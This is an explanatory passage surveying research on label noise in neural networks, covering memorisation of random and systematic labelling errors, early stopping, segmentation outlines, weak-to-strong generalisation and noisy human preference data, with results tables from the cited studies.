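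They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one on MNIST. They varied the noise from uniform, where all wrong labels are equally common, to a setting where the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to the uniform case until those two labels were almost equally common. Favouring classes that networks easily confuse did slightly less harm than favouring random ones. The noise depended only on an image's true class, so until the two labels were equally common, every kind of 7 had more correct labels than labels of any other single class.

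Another experiment, on CIFAR-10, fits the neighbourhood-vote explanation well. The researchers took the noisy examples from CIFAR-100 and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. When the extra images were pure static, accuracy didn't fall at all. A wrong label on static doesn't affect how the network classifies a photograph of a cat, because the two images are not neighbours.

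### Networks can memorise any labels

A year earlier, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) had shown that networks can also copy label errors instead of averaging them out. The researchers replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, which had no relation to the images, and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The networks reached 100% or nearly 100% accuracy on the training labels and about 10% on test images, which is no better than guessing. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

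A network can easily have enough weights to copy every wrong label in its training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, and one of the networks in the experiment had 1.6 million.

They then randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) shows the same pattern in ResNet18, a newer network, which eventually fitted both the clean and the wrong labels. Its accuracy on clean test images fell as the researchers flipped more labels.

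Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, describe these as conflicting views of how robust networks are, and suggest that the harm depends on the problem. Differences between the experiments also explain some of the conflict. Zhang replaced correct labels with noisy ones, while Rolnick kept the correct labels and added noisy ones. Zhang's networks also trained until they fitted every label, which Rolnick's could not do because the same image appeared with contradictory labels.

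In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that although networks can memorise noise, they tend to learn simple patterns first. Thousands of cat images that share a pattern push the network's weights in a consistent direction from the start, while a single wrong label adds only its own push. A network may therefore average out scattered errors at first and memorise them later in training.

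### The cat-label experiment

A network that memorises a wrong label does harm on new photographs only if the error spreads to similar inputs. To test whether it does, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, used a version of CIFAR-10 with two labels, "animal" and "object". They relabelled a random 30% of the cats as objects, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. Then they trained a large residual network to interpolation, meaning that it reproduced every training label.

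The idealised learner would still classify every cat as an animal, because 70% of the cats are labelled that way. The trained network classified roughly 30% of the test-set cats as objects. Other animals were largely unaffected, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats. In another experiment, the researchers mislabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100%. The idealised learner would switch abruptly from the correct label to the wrong one at 50%, but the network's error rate on new images rose roughly in step with the noise rate.

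In these experiments, an interpolating network's prediction is more like a random draw from the labels of similar inputs than a vote among them. This corresponds to the one-neighbour column in the table of votes above. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of the result for one-nearest-neighbour classification, under mild assumptions, and conjecture that it holds for interpolating classifiers more widely. Their conjecture covers only groups that the network could learn to recognise. For example, a simple fully connected network, which can't properly tell cats from dogs, did not confine the errors to cats.

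The wrong labels here were random flips within one class, at a rate well below the tipping point, but the network still made the errors on new cats. Whether models tolerate random label errors therefore depends on how they are trained as well as on the noise.

Voting among several networks can restore the averaging. If each network labels a given cat "object" about 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of a large group will label it "animal". Nakkiran and Bansal report that ensembles come much closer to the idealised learner than their individual members do. Their argument assumes that each member has its own independently drawn training set, but in some of their experiments, networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave a similar benefit.

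### When to stop training

If networks average first and memorise later, stopping training in between should keep the benefits of averaging and avoid memorisation. This worked in the cat experiment, where a network stopped early had not yet labelled 30% of the training cats as objects, and did not label 30% of the test cats as objects either. In similar experiments with more confusion between classes, the errors on training and test images grew together as training went on.

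Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed the two stages in a small language model that learned to add four-digit numbers. In their main experiments, 5% of the 40,000 training sums had wrong answers, for instance 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000 the model gave the right first digit for nearly all of the sums with wrong answers, although it had never seen the correct ones. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers it had memorised.

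But its accuracy on new sums stayed nearly perfect. If it had reproduced the error rate of its training labels, as the network in the cat experiment did, it would have got about 5% of the new sums wrong. Du and colleagues could decode the correct digit from a middle layer for about half of the mislabelled sums. The model still did the addition, and only the last layer replaced the correct digit with the memorised one. They found similar results at noise rates of 2% and 10%, but they expect generalisation to collapse if the rate rises far enough.

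Early stopping can also be unnecessary in image networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy only after they had memorised every car, and their accuracy hardly declined afterwards.

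Cars are an easy case because a mislabelled car has few neighbours among cats and dogs. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 of the cats and dogs. About half of these labels were right by chance, so roughly 10% of the training set was wrong. The deeper networks again did best after memorising everything, although some then visibly lost accuracy.

This is hard to reconcile with the cat-label experiment. If a network that misclassifies 20% of test images started to copy errors at a rate of 10%, its error should rise to about 26%. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found no such general rise in the large networks. However, they compared earlier and later stages of the same training run. A flat curve shows that fitting the last wrong labels did not lower accuracy further, but the network may still be worse than one trained on clean labels. The accuracy the networks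 settled at did vary considerably with the share of random labels.

They also give a mathematical model in which memorisation is harmless. It uses a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from the training labels, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity. A fraction ε of the labels are random and the rest follow a simple linear rule. The similarity measure has a component of strength μ₁, which learns the rule, and one of strength μ⋆, which fits individual examples. In the limit of large datasets with many input dimensions, early stopping helps only if

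μ₁/μ⋆ > 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 20% random labels, the threshold is about 0.83. Below it, accuracy on new inputs keeps improving until interpolation. The second component can fit a wrong label at its training example while hardly changing predictions elsewhere, much like the exceptions in the addition model. Exactly at the threshold, the interpolating solution is better than stopping earlier with any kernel in the family. The researchers say it is an open question whether large networks learn a similar division of labour.

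Networks do not always average out label errors before they start memorising them. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used the whole training set for every update, and at the start the networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. Liu and Lu suggest that in this kind of training, each mislabelled example can have a stronger effect on the updates than a correctly labelled one. Stopping very early would not have avoided memorisation in these experiments.

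### Regularisation, model size and data

Regularisation methods are meant to keep a network from fitting its training set too closely. Two common methods are weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They don't reliably prevent memorisation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with both still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels, although weight decay stopped another network, AlexNet, from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10. Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned dropout can hinder the fitting of noise without reducing accuracy on real data. For a kernel classifier on MNIST, Nakkiran and Bansal found that stronger regularisation reduced the copied errors on both training and test images and brought the outputs closer to the idealised learner's.

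The effect of regularisation depends on model size. In the modular addition task, Liu and Lu found that test error was highest near the size at which a network could just fit all the labels. Smaller networks often gave the true answer even for mislabelled training sums, because they lacked the capacity to memorise the wrong labels. Much larger networks fitted the wrong labels but still generalised better as they grew. Stronger weight decay moved the peak in test error to larger sizes, so the same weight decay may help one network and harm another.

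With 80% of the labels wrong, the large networks answered new sums poorly, but they still contained the rule. Each neuron's weights roughly followed a wave across the numbers 0 to 112. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. The frequencies they removed largely encoded the memorized wrong labels. The method relies on the known mathematical structure of modular addition, and a more general way of separating the neurons worked less well.

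More data provides more neighbours, but this helps only if the network combines their labels. A classifier that follows the single nearest example errs on 30% of the cats whether the training set contains a thousand cats or a million. For the same reason, Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect interpolating networks to approach the idealised learner, even if the dataset and network grow together without limit. The theorem by Priebe and colleagues does not contradict this, because it assumes a learner whose outputs converge to the label frequencies.

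How well a network averages out label errors also depends on how many examples it has of each kind of input. When Gu and colleagues varied the balance between two classes but kept the total number of examples fixed, label errors did more harm the more unequal the classes were. A rare class starts with few correct examples. Gu and colleagues also found that networks pretrained on other data were more robust to label errors than networks starting from random weights. Unlike random flips, the wrong labels in their experiments were more likely on difficult images, because they came from other trained models.

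## Experiments in which networks learn systematic errors

When a network is trained, correct labels on similar examples can outweigh a wrong label. Several research groups have tested this by changing which examples are mislabeled while keeping the share of wrong labels fixed or nearly fixed.

### Scattered and clustered errors at the same rate

Drory and colleagues made 20% of the labels in MNIST wrong, in one version by scattering the errors at random and in another by concentrating them in groups of similar images. To find these groups, they trained a network on the correct labels and took the 256 values its next-to-last layer produced for each image. For each digit, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into groups with similar values, then gave every image in one group the same wrong label. Splitting each digit into ten groups made about 10% of all labels wrong, and splitting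 it into two made about 50% wrong.

The network classified nearly 100% of the test digits correctly when the label errors were scattered, but only about 80% when they were clustered. This drop in accuracy equals the noise rate, as expected if the network copies the errors. About 20% of test digits resemble a relabelled group, so the training examples most similar to them all have the wrong label.

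The two versions also differed in their wrong labels, which could be any class for the scattered errors but were a single replacement per digit for the clustered ones. That difference can't explain the gap, because random flips to a single replacement did little harm until nearly half the labels were wrong. Random and clustered errors can even have the same transition matrix. If 20% of the 3s have the label "8", the entry is 0.2 whether someone picked those 3s at random or picked all the ones with a particular shape.

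The design favours a clear contrast between scattered and systematic errors, because early stopping kept the networks from memorising scattered errors and the clusters were groups that a similar network had already learned to tell apart. An annotator's habitual errors might follow a distinction that networks represent less well.

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* compares four kinds of noise on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Two of them are random flips and class-conditional noise. The third flips labels within clusters of similar images. For the fourth, the researchers trained a network to give graded probabilities, picked the images that it rated most similar to another class, and gave them that class's label. They call this "feature-dependent" noise. A small convolutional network trained on each version had the following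 accuracy on correctly labelled test images:

| Noise rate | Random flips | Class-conditional | Clustered | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 15% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 45% | 88% | 86% | 70% | 67% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |

The clustered errors did less harm here than in Drory and colleagues' experiment. At a noise rate of 35%, a network that copied all of them would be right about 65% of the time, but this network was right 83% of the time. The labels in the chosen clusters were flipped randomly, which may have left some clusters with correct labels or with wrong labels that disagreed with each other.

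More data did not help against the feature-dependent errors. With 35% noise, the network reached 77% accuracy on a tenth of the training set and 76% on all of it. Under random flips, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 82% to 89%. Dropout also helped much less against clustered and feature-dependent errors. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, it improved accuracy by 18% under random flips at a noise rate of 25% and by 21% under class-conditional noise, but by only 1% for clustered errors and 6% for feature-dependent ones.

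The feature-dependent errors were also the hardest to notice. The researchers added the same kind of noise to the validation labels as to the training labels, as would happen if one team labelled all the data. At a noise rate of 35%, the network trained on feature-dependent errors agreed with 83% of its validation labels, and the one trained on random flips agreed with 58%. Anyone choosing between the networks by these scores would pick the first, which is 13 points less accurate.

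### Errors near the class boundary and far from it

Oyen and colleagues used artificial data so that they knew the true class probabilities for every input. The examples were points on a plane, divided into up to ten classes that each formed a cloud. Some clouds overlapped and others lay well apart. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on 100 examples per class. With 10% or 20% of the labels wrong, the network tolerated random flips, but its accuracy fell significantly under their worst-case noise, which mainly relabels the clearest examples as the second most likely class.

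Flips near a class boundary do less damage, partly because some of them help. Suppose 55% of the examples at some point belong to class A and 45% to class B. The best prediction there is A, which is weakened by relabelling an A as B but strengthened by relabelling a B as A. Oyen and colleagues' boundary noise does both, because it most often flips the examples least typical of their own class, and these include the Bs that lie among As. Even if the prediction changes to B, accuracy at that point falls only from 55% to 45%.

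Deep inside A's cloud there are no Bs to relabel, so every flip counts against the correct class. Once wrong labels are the majority in an area, the network learns a new boundary around it and misclassifies nearly every test example inside. For the idealised learner, each wrong label is as effective on clear inputs as on ambiguous ones, but only if every flip takes a label away from the leading class. Noise at the boundary is less effective because some of its flips add labels to the leading class instead.

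This result holds more firmly for artificial points than for photographs. When Oyen and colleagues used points with five coordinates, the difference between the effects of feature-dependent and class-conditional noise shrank as the number of classes grew. On CIFAR-10, they tested four training methods meant to resist noise. They chose the wrong labels by how closely an image resembled other classes, and did not use their worst-case noise. At a noise rate of 20%, each method's accuracy was within two percentage points of its accuracy under class-conditional noise, sometimes above and sometimes below.

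In both the Fashion-MNIST experiment and the study by Oyen and colleagues, the most harmful errors are those that make up most of the labels in a region where the network would otherwise have been right. The results seem to contradict each other because flips near the class boundaries did the most harm on Fashion-MNIST. But a network classifies about nine in ten Fashion-MNIST images correctly, so the 35% that are closest to another class include many that are not really ambiguous. Relabelling them as the class they resemble creates a solid band of wrong labels, and the network moves its boundary to the far side of the band. At a noise rate of 5%, the flips reached only the most ambiguous images, and accuracy was only two points lower than with random flips.

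### Distorted outlines of brain tumours

Segmentation networks label each pixel of an image, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. Annotators draw the training outlines by hand, and their habits can make the outlines too tight, too loose or off to one side. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) tested how much such errors matter by distorting the training outlines in several ways. They used about 16,000 brain scan slices, 7,729 of which showed a tumour. They trained four networks, including three that could also learn from scans without outlines.

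They measured the results with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the correct area, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect outline scores 1. The table gives the fall in the score relative to training on undistorted outlines:

| Distortion of the training outlines | Fall in Dice score |
|---|---|
| Random warp, typical displacement 2 pixels | none measurable |
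| Random warp, typical displacement 20 pixels | 4–6% |
| Whole outline shifted by 5 pixels | about 10% |
| Whole outline shifted by 30 pixels | 27% for one network, about 53% for the other three |
| Left side of every tumour removed | 5–8% |
| Random rectangle removed, sides 50–100% of the tumour's height and width | smaller than for the left side |
| Random rectangle removed, sides 0–100% of the tumour's height and width | none |

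The random warp distorted each outline by moving nine control points in random directions. Even with displacements of 20 pixels, which Vorontsov and Kadoury call unrealistically large, it did less harm than a constant shift of 5 pixels. A network can't recover the correct position from outlines that are all off by the same amount.

The three cropping schemes come closest to a matched comparison, because Vorontsov and Kadoury intended each to remove half of the tumour on average. The two random schemes probably did not remove equal amounts. If the side lengths are independent and all values in the range are equally likely, the rectangles in the last row cover an average of 25% of the box around the tumour, and those in the row above cover 56%.

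The tipping point explains the difference between these two schemes well. A rectangle whose sides are at least half as long as the box's always covers the centre of the box, so the label there is never correct. If the sides can be any length, the rectangle covers the centre with probability (ln 2)², or about 48%, and every other point less often. Each tumour pixel then has the correct label more than half the time, and the networks' performance did not drop.

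Removing the left side did surprisingly little harm. A network that copied this error fully would outline only half of each tumour and score 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, a fall of a third, but the networks lost only 5–8%. This is possibly because the two halves of a tumour look alike, so a network that relies on the appearance of the tissue can't distinguish the half to leave out. It would then score best by outlining the whole tumour, which scores 0.67 against the cropped labels, while marking a random half of the pixels would score only 0.5. If this is right, a network copies a systematic error only to the extent that it can recognise where the error applies.

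Vorontsov and Kadoury's experiment may, however, overstate how well networks tolerate random errors in a fixed dataset, because they drew a new warp or rectangle every time the network saw a scan. Over many passes, the network received many versions of each outline, as if a different annotator had drawn each one. An ordinary dataset has one fixed outline per scan, whose error the network can memorise. This weakens the comparison with systematic errors, because redrawing doesn't help the network against a constant shift.

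One of Vorontsov and Kadoury's tests used fixed random errors. Before training, they swapped the outlines at random among a given percentage of the scans, as happens when someone mixes up files. The Dice score fell far more than when they discarded the same percentage of scans. These errors are random in the sense that matters for training, because nothing in a scan predicts that it will receive another patient's outline, although Vorontsov and Kadoury class them as biased.

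### Outlines that are wrong for one group

Annotation errors can also affect one group of people more than another. In dermatology, for instance, annotators may draw the edges of a skin lesion differently on dark skin, where the contrast is lower. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank et al., 2026) simulated such an error with 30,000 photographs of faces, each with a mask marking the pixels that the network should select. The experiment left the men's masks unchanged and trimmed the edges of a chosen share of the women's masks.

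They scored the trained network by the area where its mask and the reference mask overlap, divided by the total area that the two cover. The table shows by how many percentage points the score for men exceeded the score for women, first with the original masks as the reference and then with the trimmed ones:

| Women's masks trimmed | Gap measured with original masks | Gap measured with trimmed masks |
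|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 21.0 | about 2.6 |

The true gap tripled between 50% and 75%, as trimmed masks became the clear majority among women. The gap a developer would measure with the available masks shrank, because the network increasingly reproduced the error in those masks.

To reproduce the error, the network had to recognise which faces it applied to. As the share of trimmed masks rose from zero to 100%, the distance between the network's average internal representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. Some separation existed even with no trimmed masks because the faces look different, but training on the biased masks rewarded further separation.

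A network can learn to associate a systematic label error with even an arbitrary cue. In another experiment, Parikh and colleagues used microscope images of single cells with outlines in two styles, one tight and one about 4% larger. They tinted some of the images and gave a share of the tinted ones the looser outlines. When that share was 25%, 50% and 100%, the network's true score was 0.4, 1.3 and 3.8 points lower on tinted cells than on untinted ones. The tint was unrelated to cell shape, but the network learned to draw looser outlines on tinted images.

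These experiments vary how common a systematic error is within one group, but they don't compare it with random errors of the same size. They therefore support the claim that networks copy systematic errors, but not any estimate of how much worse those errors are than random ones.

### When instance-dependent noise is not systematic

Noise that depends on the input can still be easy to outvote. The input may determine whether a label is wrong, or only which wrong class it names. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the second kind on MNIST with random flips and with "biased" noise, which always replaces a digit with the next one, so that a 5 becomes a 6. The instance-dependent version used another trained network's probabilities to choose the wrong label, so a 5 that looks a little like a 3 would often be labeled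 "3". All three versions had the same share of correct labels.

Random flips had little effect on accuracy. With biased noise, accuracy collapsed when about half of the labels were wrong, and the curve for instance-dependent noise lay between the two. The tipping points predict this order, because instance-dependent noise, which is drawn from another network's probabilities, spreads the wrong labels over more classes than biased noise does but over fewer than random flips do. At a noise rate of 30%, all three networks still performed well. The instance-dependent errors followed the shape of the digit, but most digits of any given shape kept their correct label.

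*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) generates noise in a similar way. A trained classifier determines which wrong diagnosis an image is likely to receive. Each image's chance of a wrong label is drawn at random around the chosen noise rate, regardless of what the image shows, so two nearly identical X-rays can have quite different chances. The benchmark calls this noise "instance-dependent" even though nobody could predict from the image whether its label is wrong. Ma and colleagues tested ten training methods designed for noisy labels on seven medical datasets and found that they performed much worse at high noise rates and with the errors that occur naturally in clinical data.

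Islam and colleagues show that the structure of instance-dependent noise can matter a great deal when the noise rate is high. They compared two sets of noisy labels for CIFAR-10. They produced their own set by running classifiers on degraded images, while an earlier set by Gu and colleagues came from running imperfect classifiers on clean images. They then trained networks on the clean images with each set of labels, using either ordinary training or Co-Teaching. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, and each is trained only on the examples whose labels the other fits easily. This selection is based on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones.

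| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers, clean images | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Images with very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Images with added static | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% |

Ordinary training lost only three or four points from the change in structure, but Co-Teaching lost more than twenty. Islam and colleagues trace this to classes whose labels are wrongly given to images from many other classes. Static made the classifiers label many different things as frogs, so the share of images labeled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of those images showed one. When so many examples have the same wrong label, that label becomes easy to fit, so Co-Teaching keeps wrong labels and discards correct ones. At noise rates of about 11% and 19%, the source of the errors made little difference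 to either method.

### Errors made by people and by web searches

Synthetic noise lets researchers control the structure of the errors, but it may not resemble the errors annotators make. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIFAR-10N, for which crowd workers relabelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three labels for each image. A single worker's label was wrong for about 17% or 18% of images, and the majority label for about 9%. The noisiest set has 40% wrong labels, far more than an ordinary labelling run would produce, because it uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one.

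Wei and colleagues found that human errors depended on the individual image, not only on its class, and caused problems for training methods that class-conditional synthetic noise did not cause. An ordinary network reached about 93% accuracy when trained on the original labels, about 85% on one worker's labels and 78% on the noisiest set.

The earlier estimate was that the noisiest labels change the best possible prediction for at most 4% of images. Even if the network got all of those images wrong, most of that last 15-point loss would remain. Much of the loss probably comes from memorising individual wrong labels, whose effect the network could have corrected by averaging better over similar images. So not all of the results on CIFAR-10N are evidence of systematic error, even though people made the errors and the errors depended on the image.

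Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, reached an apparently contrary result when they studied errors from web searches. They searched the web for pictures of the classes in two image datasets and had people check whether each picture showed the intended class. They then replaced a set share of the training images, up to 80%, with search results that showed something else. For comparison, they gave random labels to the same share of the original images. At the same noise rate, networks generalised better with the web errors than with the random labels.

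This fits the other experiments if we consider which test images the errors affect. A search for "ladybird" may return a toy or a drawing of one, or a different red beetle. These mislabelled pictures often resemble real ladybirds and may even help the network recognise them. If a picture shows something outside the dataset's classes, the test set has no images of that kind for the network to misclassify. This is probably also why mislabelled images from another dataset did less damage in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment.

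Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, attached their random labels to ordinary images of the tested classes. A network that memorises these labels can repeat the errors on similar test images, as in the cat-label experiment. The two versions also differed in their images, and Oyen and colleagues note that this makes studies with web labels hard to interpret.

Errors from web searches also differ in kind from annotators' errors. A bad search result adds a picture to a class where it doesn't belong, without changing the other pictures' labels, whereas the poodle annotator mislabels a kind of picture that is also in the test set.

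## What a language model copies from a flawed supervisor

A language model's supervisor may be unable to give the right label, unlike the poodle annotator, who could label poodles correctly after one reminder. A person reviewing a long program can miss a flaw that the model could find, and a small model that labels data for a larger one fails on questions the larger one could answer. Many of these errors are systematic, and if the stronger model copies them all, it ends up no better than its supervisor.

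### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives its ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

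gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The fraction of the accuracy gap recovered is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one of the smaller experiments, an old image network with 56.6% accuracy labelled the training images. The student reached 64.2% with those labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points, or about 42%.

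When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between them on 22 language tasks. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Students probably outperform their supervisors because they have already learned much of what a task requires during pretraining, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task it is.

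The students still copied some errors. Burns and colleagues often found that a student agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right. A student that is always right would agree exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement above that level must come from shared errors.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The student must have learned patterns that predict the supervisor's errors on new inputs, because it had not yet seen any example twice and so could not have been repeating memorised labels. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked would have raised the gap recovered by 15 percentage points. Stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels peaked gained only about 5 of those points,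 because copying the supervisor's errors also raises that agreement.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They warn that this may not hold for the errors of human supervisors, because future models will probably have good internal representations of human behavior, including human mistakes.

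### Equal accuracy, different errors

If that explanation is right, a student should do worse when the errors are easier to copy, even if they are no more common. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a medium-sized language model computes for a set of science questions. The student used all the features, while each supervisor used only the first k, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the remaining features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled 13,000 more for the student.

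| Errors in the student's training labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Those of a supervisor that the student can reproduce exactly | Student hardly better than the supervisor |
| Random flips, with the same label accuracy | Student substantially more accurate than its labels |
| Those of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | Student about as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips |

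In the third case, the labels contained both kinds of error. The student averaged out the random flips and kept the supervisor's own errors.

A second test trained full language models on six sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set was a weak supervisor's actual labels. The other five were correct labels with as many flipped as the supervisor had got wrong. The flips were made at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the examples where a strong model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. The students recovered very different amounts of the performance gap across the six sets. They copied errors on long prompts much sooner than they copied the weak supervisor's errors, whereas with random flips they often kept improving throughout training. Prompt length is easy to detect, and the longest prompts, like the poodles, have no correctly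 labelled neighbours.

The last test changed only how easy the errors were to copy. The researchers added a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every prompt, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The labels and their errors stayed the same, but the student could now match them by repeating the answer in the prompt. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A modified training method that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label, recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks but only 0.046 here. This is an extreme case, since the student also saw the supervisor's answer during testing. But it shows that how much a student copies can change even when the number of errors and the inputs they fall on stay the same.

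### How much of an error reaches the student

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for the student's improvement. Let f be the true function, g the supervisor's and s the student's, and let ‖a − b‖² be the average squared difference between two functions. Then

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²

The last term is the misfit, the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. A student that reproduces its labels exactly has a misfit of 0, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

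The proof is geometric. The student can learn any function in some set, and training selects the one closest to g. The set is convex, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. If f is in the set, so is a point a small fraction t of the way from s to f. That point can't be closer to g than s is:

‖s + t(f − s) − g‖² ≥ ‖s − g‖²

Multiplying this out, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that the average product of f − s and s − g is at least zero. The angle at s in the triangle formed by f, s and g is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the side from g to f is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides, as claimed.

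The theorem requires squared error, unlimited data and a convex set of functions, such as all linear functions of the student's features. It also requires that the student can represent the truth. Without that condition, a large misfit might only mean that the student can't learn the task. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows a finite sample and a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms.

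Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, go further for linear learners and calculate which part of an error the student inherits. In the simplest case, the student outputs the best approximation to its labels that its features allow. Any supervisor's error then splits into a part that those features can express and a part that they can't:

supervisor's error = expressible part + inexpressible part

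student's error = floor + expressible part

The floor is the error the student would have even with correct labels. If the floor is zero, the misfit between student and supervisor equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express, and the student improves on the supervisor by exactly the amount that Charikar and colleagues guarantee.

Suppose, to put their two-dimensional example in concrete terms, that supervisors mark handwritten essays and the student sees only typed copies. The true mark depends partly on neatness, which the student can't see, and this gives it a floor of 2. Some supervisors misjudge neatness, and others misjudge the value of length, which the student can see:

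| Group | Supervisor misjudges | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | neatness | 8 | 2 |
| First | length | 2 | 4 |
| Second | length | 8 | 10 |
| Second | neatness | 2 | 2 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both groups, but their students' average error is 3 in the first group and 6 in the second. Within the first group, the less accurate supervisor trains the better student. The error about neatness is systematic for anyone who sees the handwriting, but the student has nothing to predict it from, so it has no more lasting effect than random noise. The segmentation networks probably also had nothing to predict the missing left halves of tumours from.

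Unlabelled data generally can't show which case applies. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit the same supervisor labels and student outputs, so only correct labels can distinguish them. Training the student on a particular supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 under one truth and lowers it by 3 under the other.

These results assume squared error and the same linear learning rule for all supervisors, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. Their setup is closest to the linear-classifier test by Burns and colleagues. Training all the weights of a large language model is not a linear procedure, so the theory applies only by analogy when GPT-4 is the student.

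### Human preference labels

Much of the human supervision of chatbots consists of comparing two answers to a prompt and marking the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, or to train the chatbot directly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.58% of the comparisons are wrong in one public dataset, HelpSteer, and 38.97% in another, HH-RLHF. It describes these errors as typically instance-dependent, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

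Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random with systematic errors at equal rates. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on HH-RLHF after flipping some of the preferences. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other they chose them by the length of the answers, so that the labels favoured shorter ones. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the preferred answer higher on test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. DPO is a standard method for training directly on preferences, and Dr. DPO is a variant designed to resist noise:

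| Preferences flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

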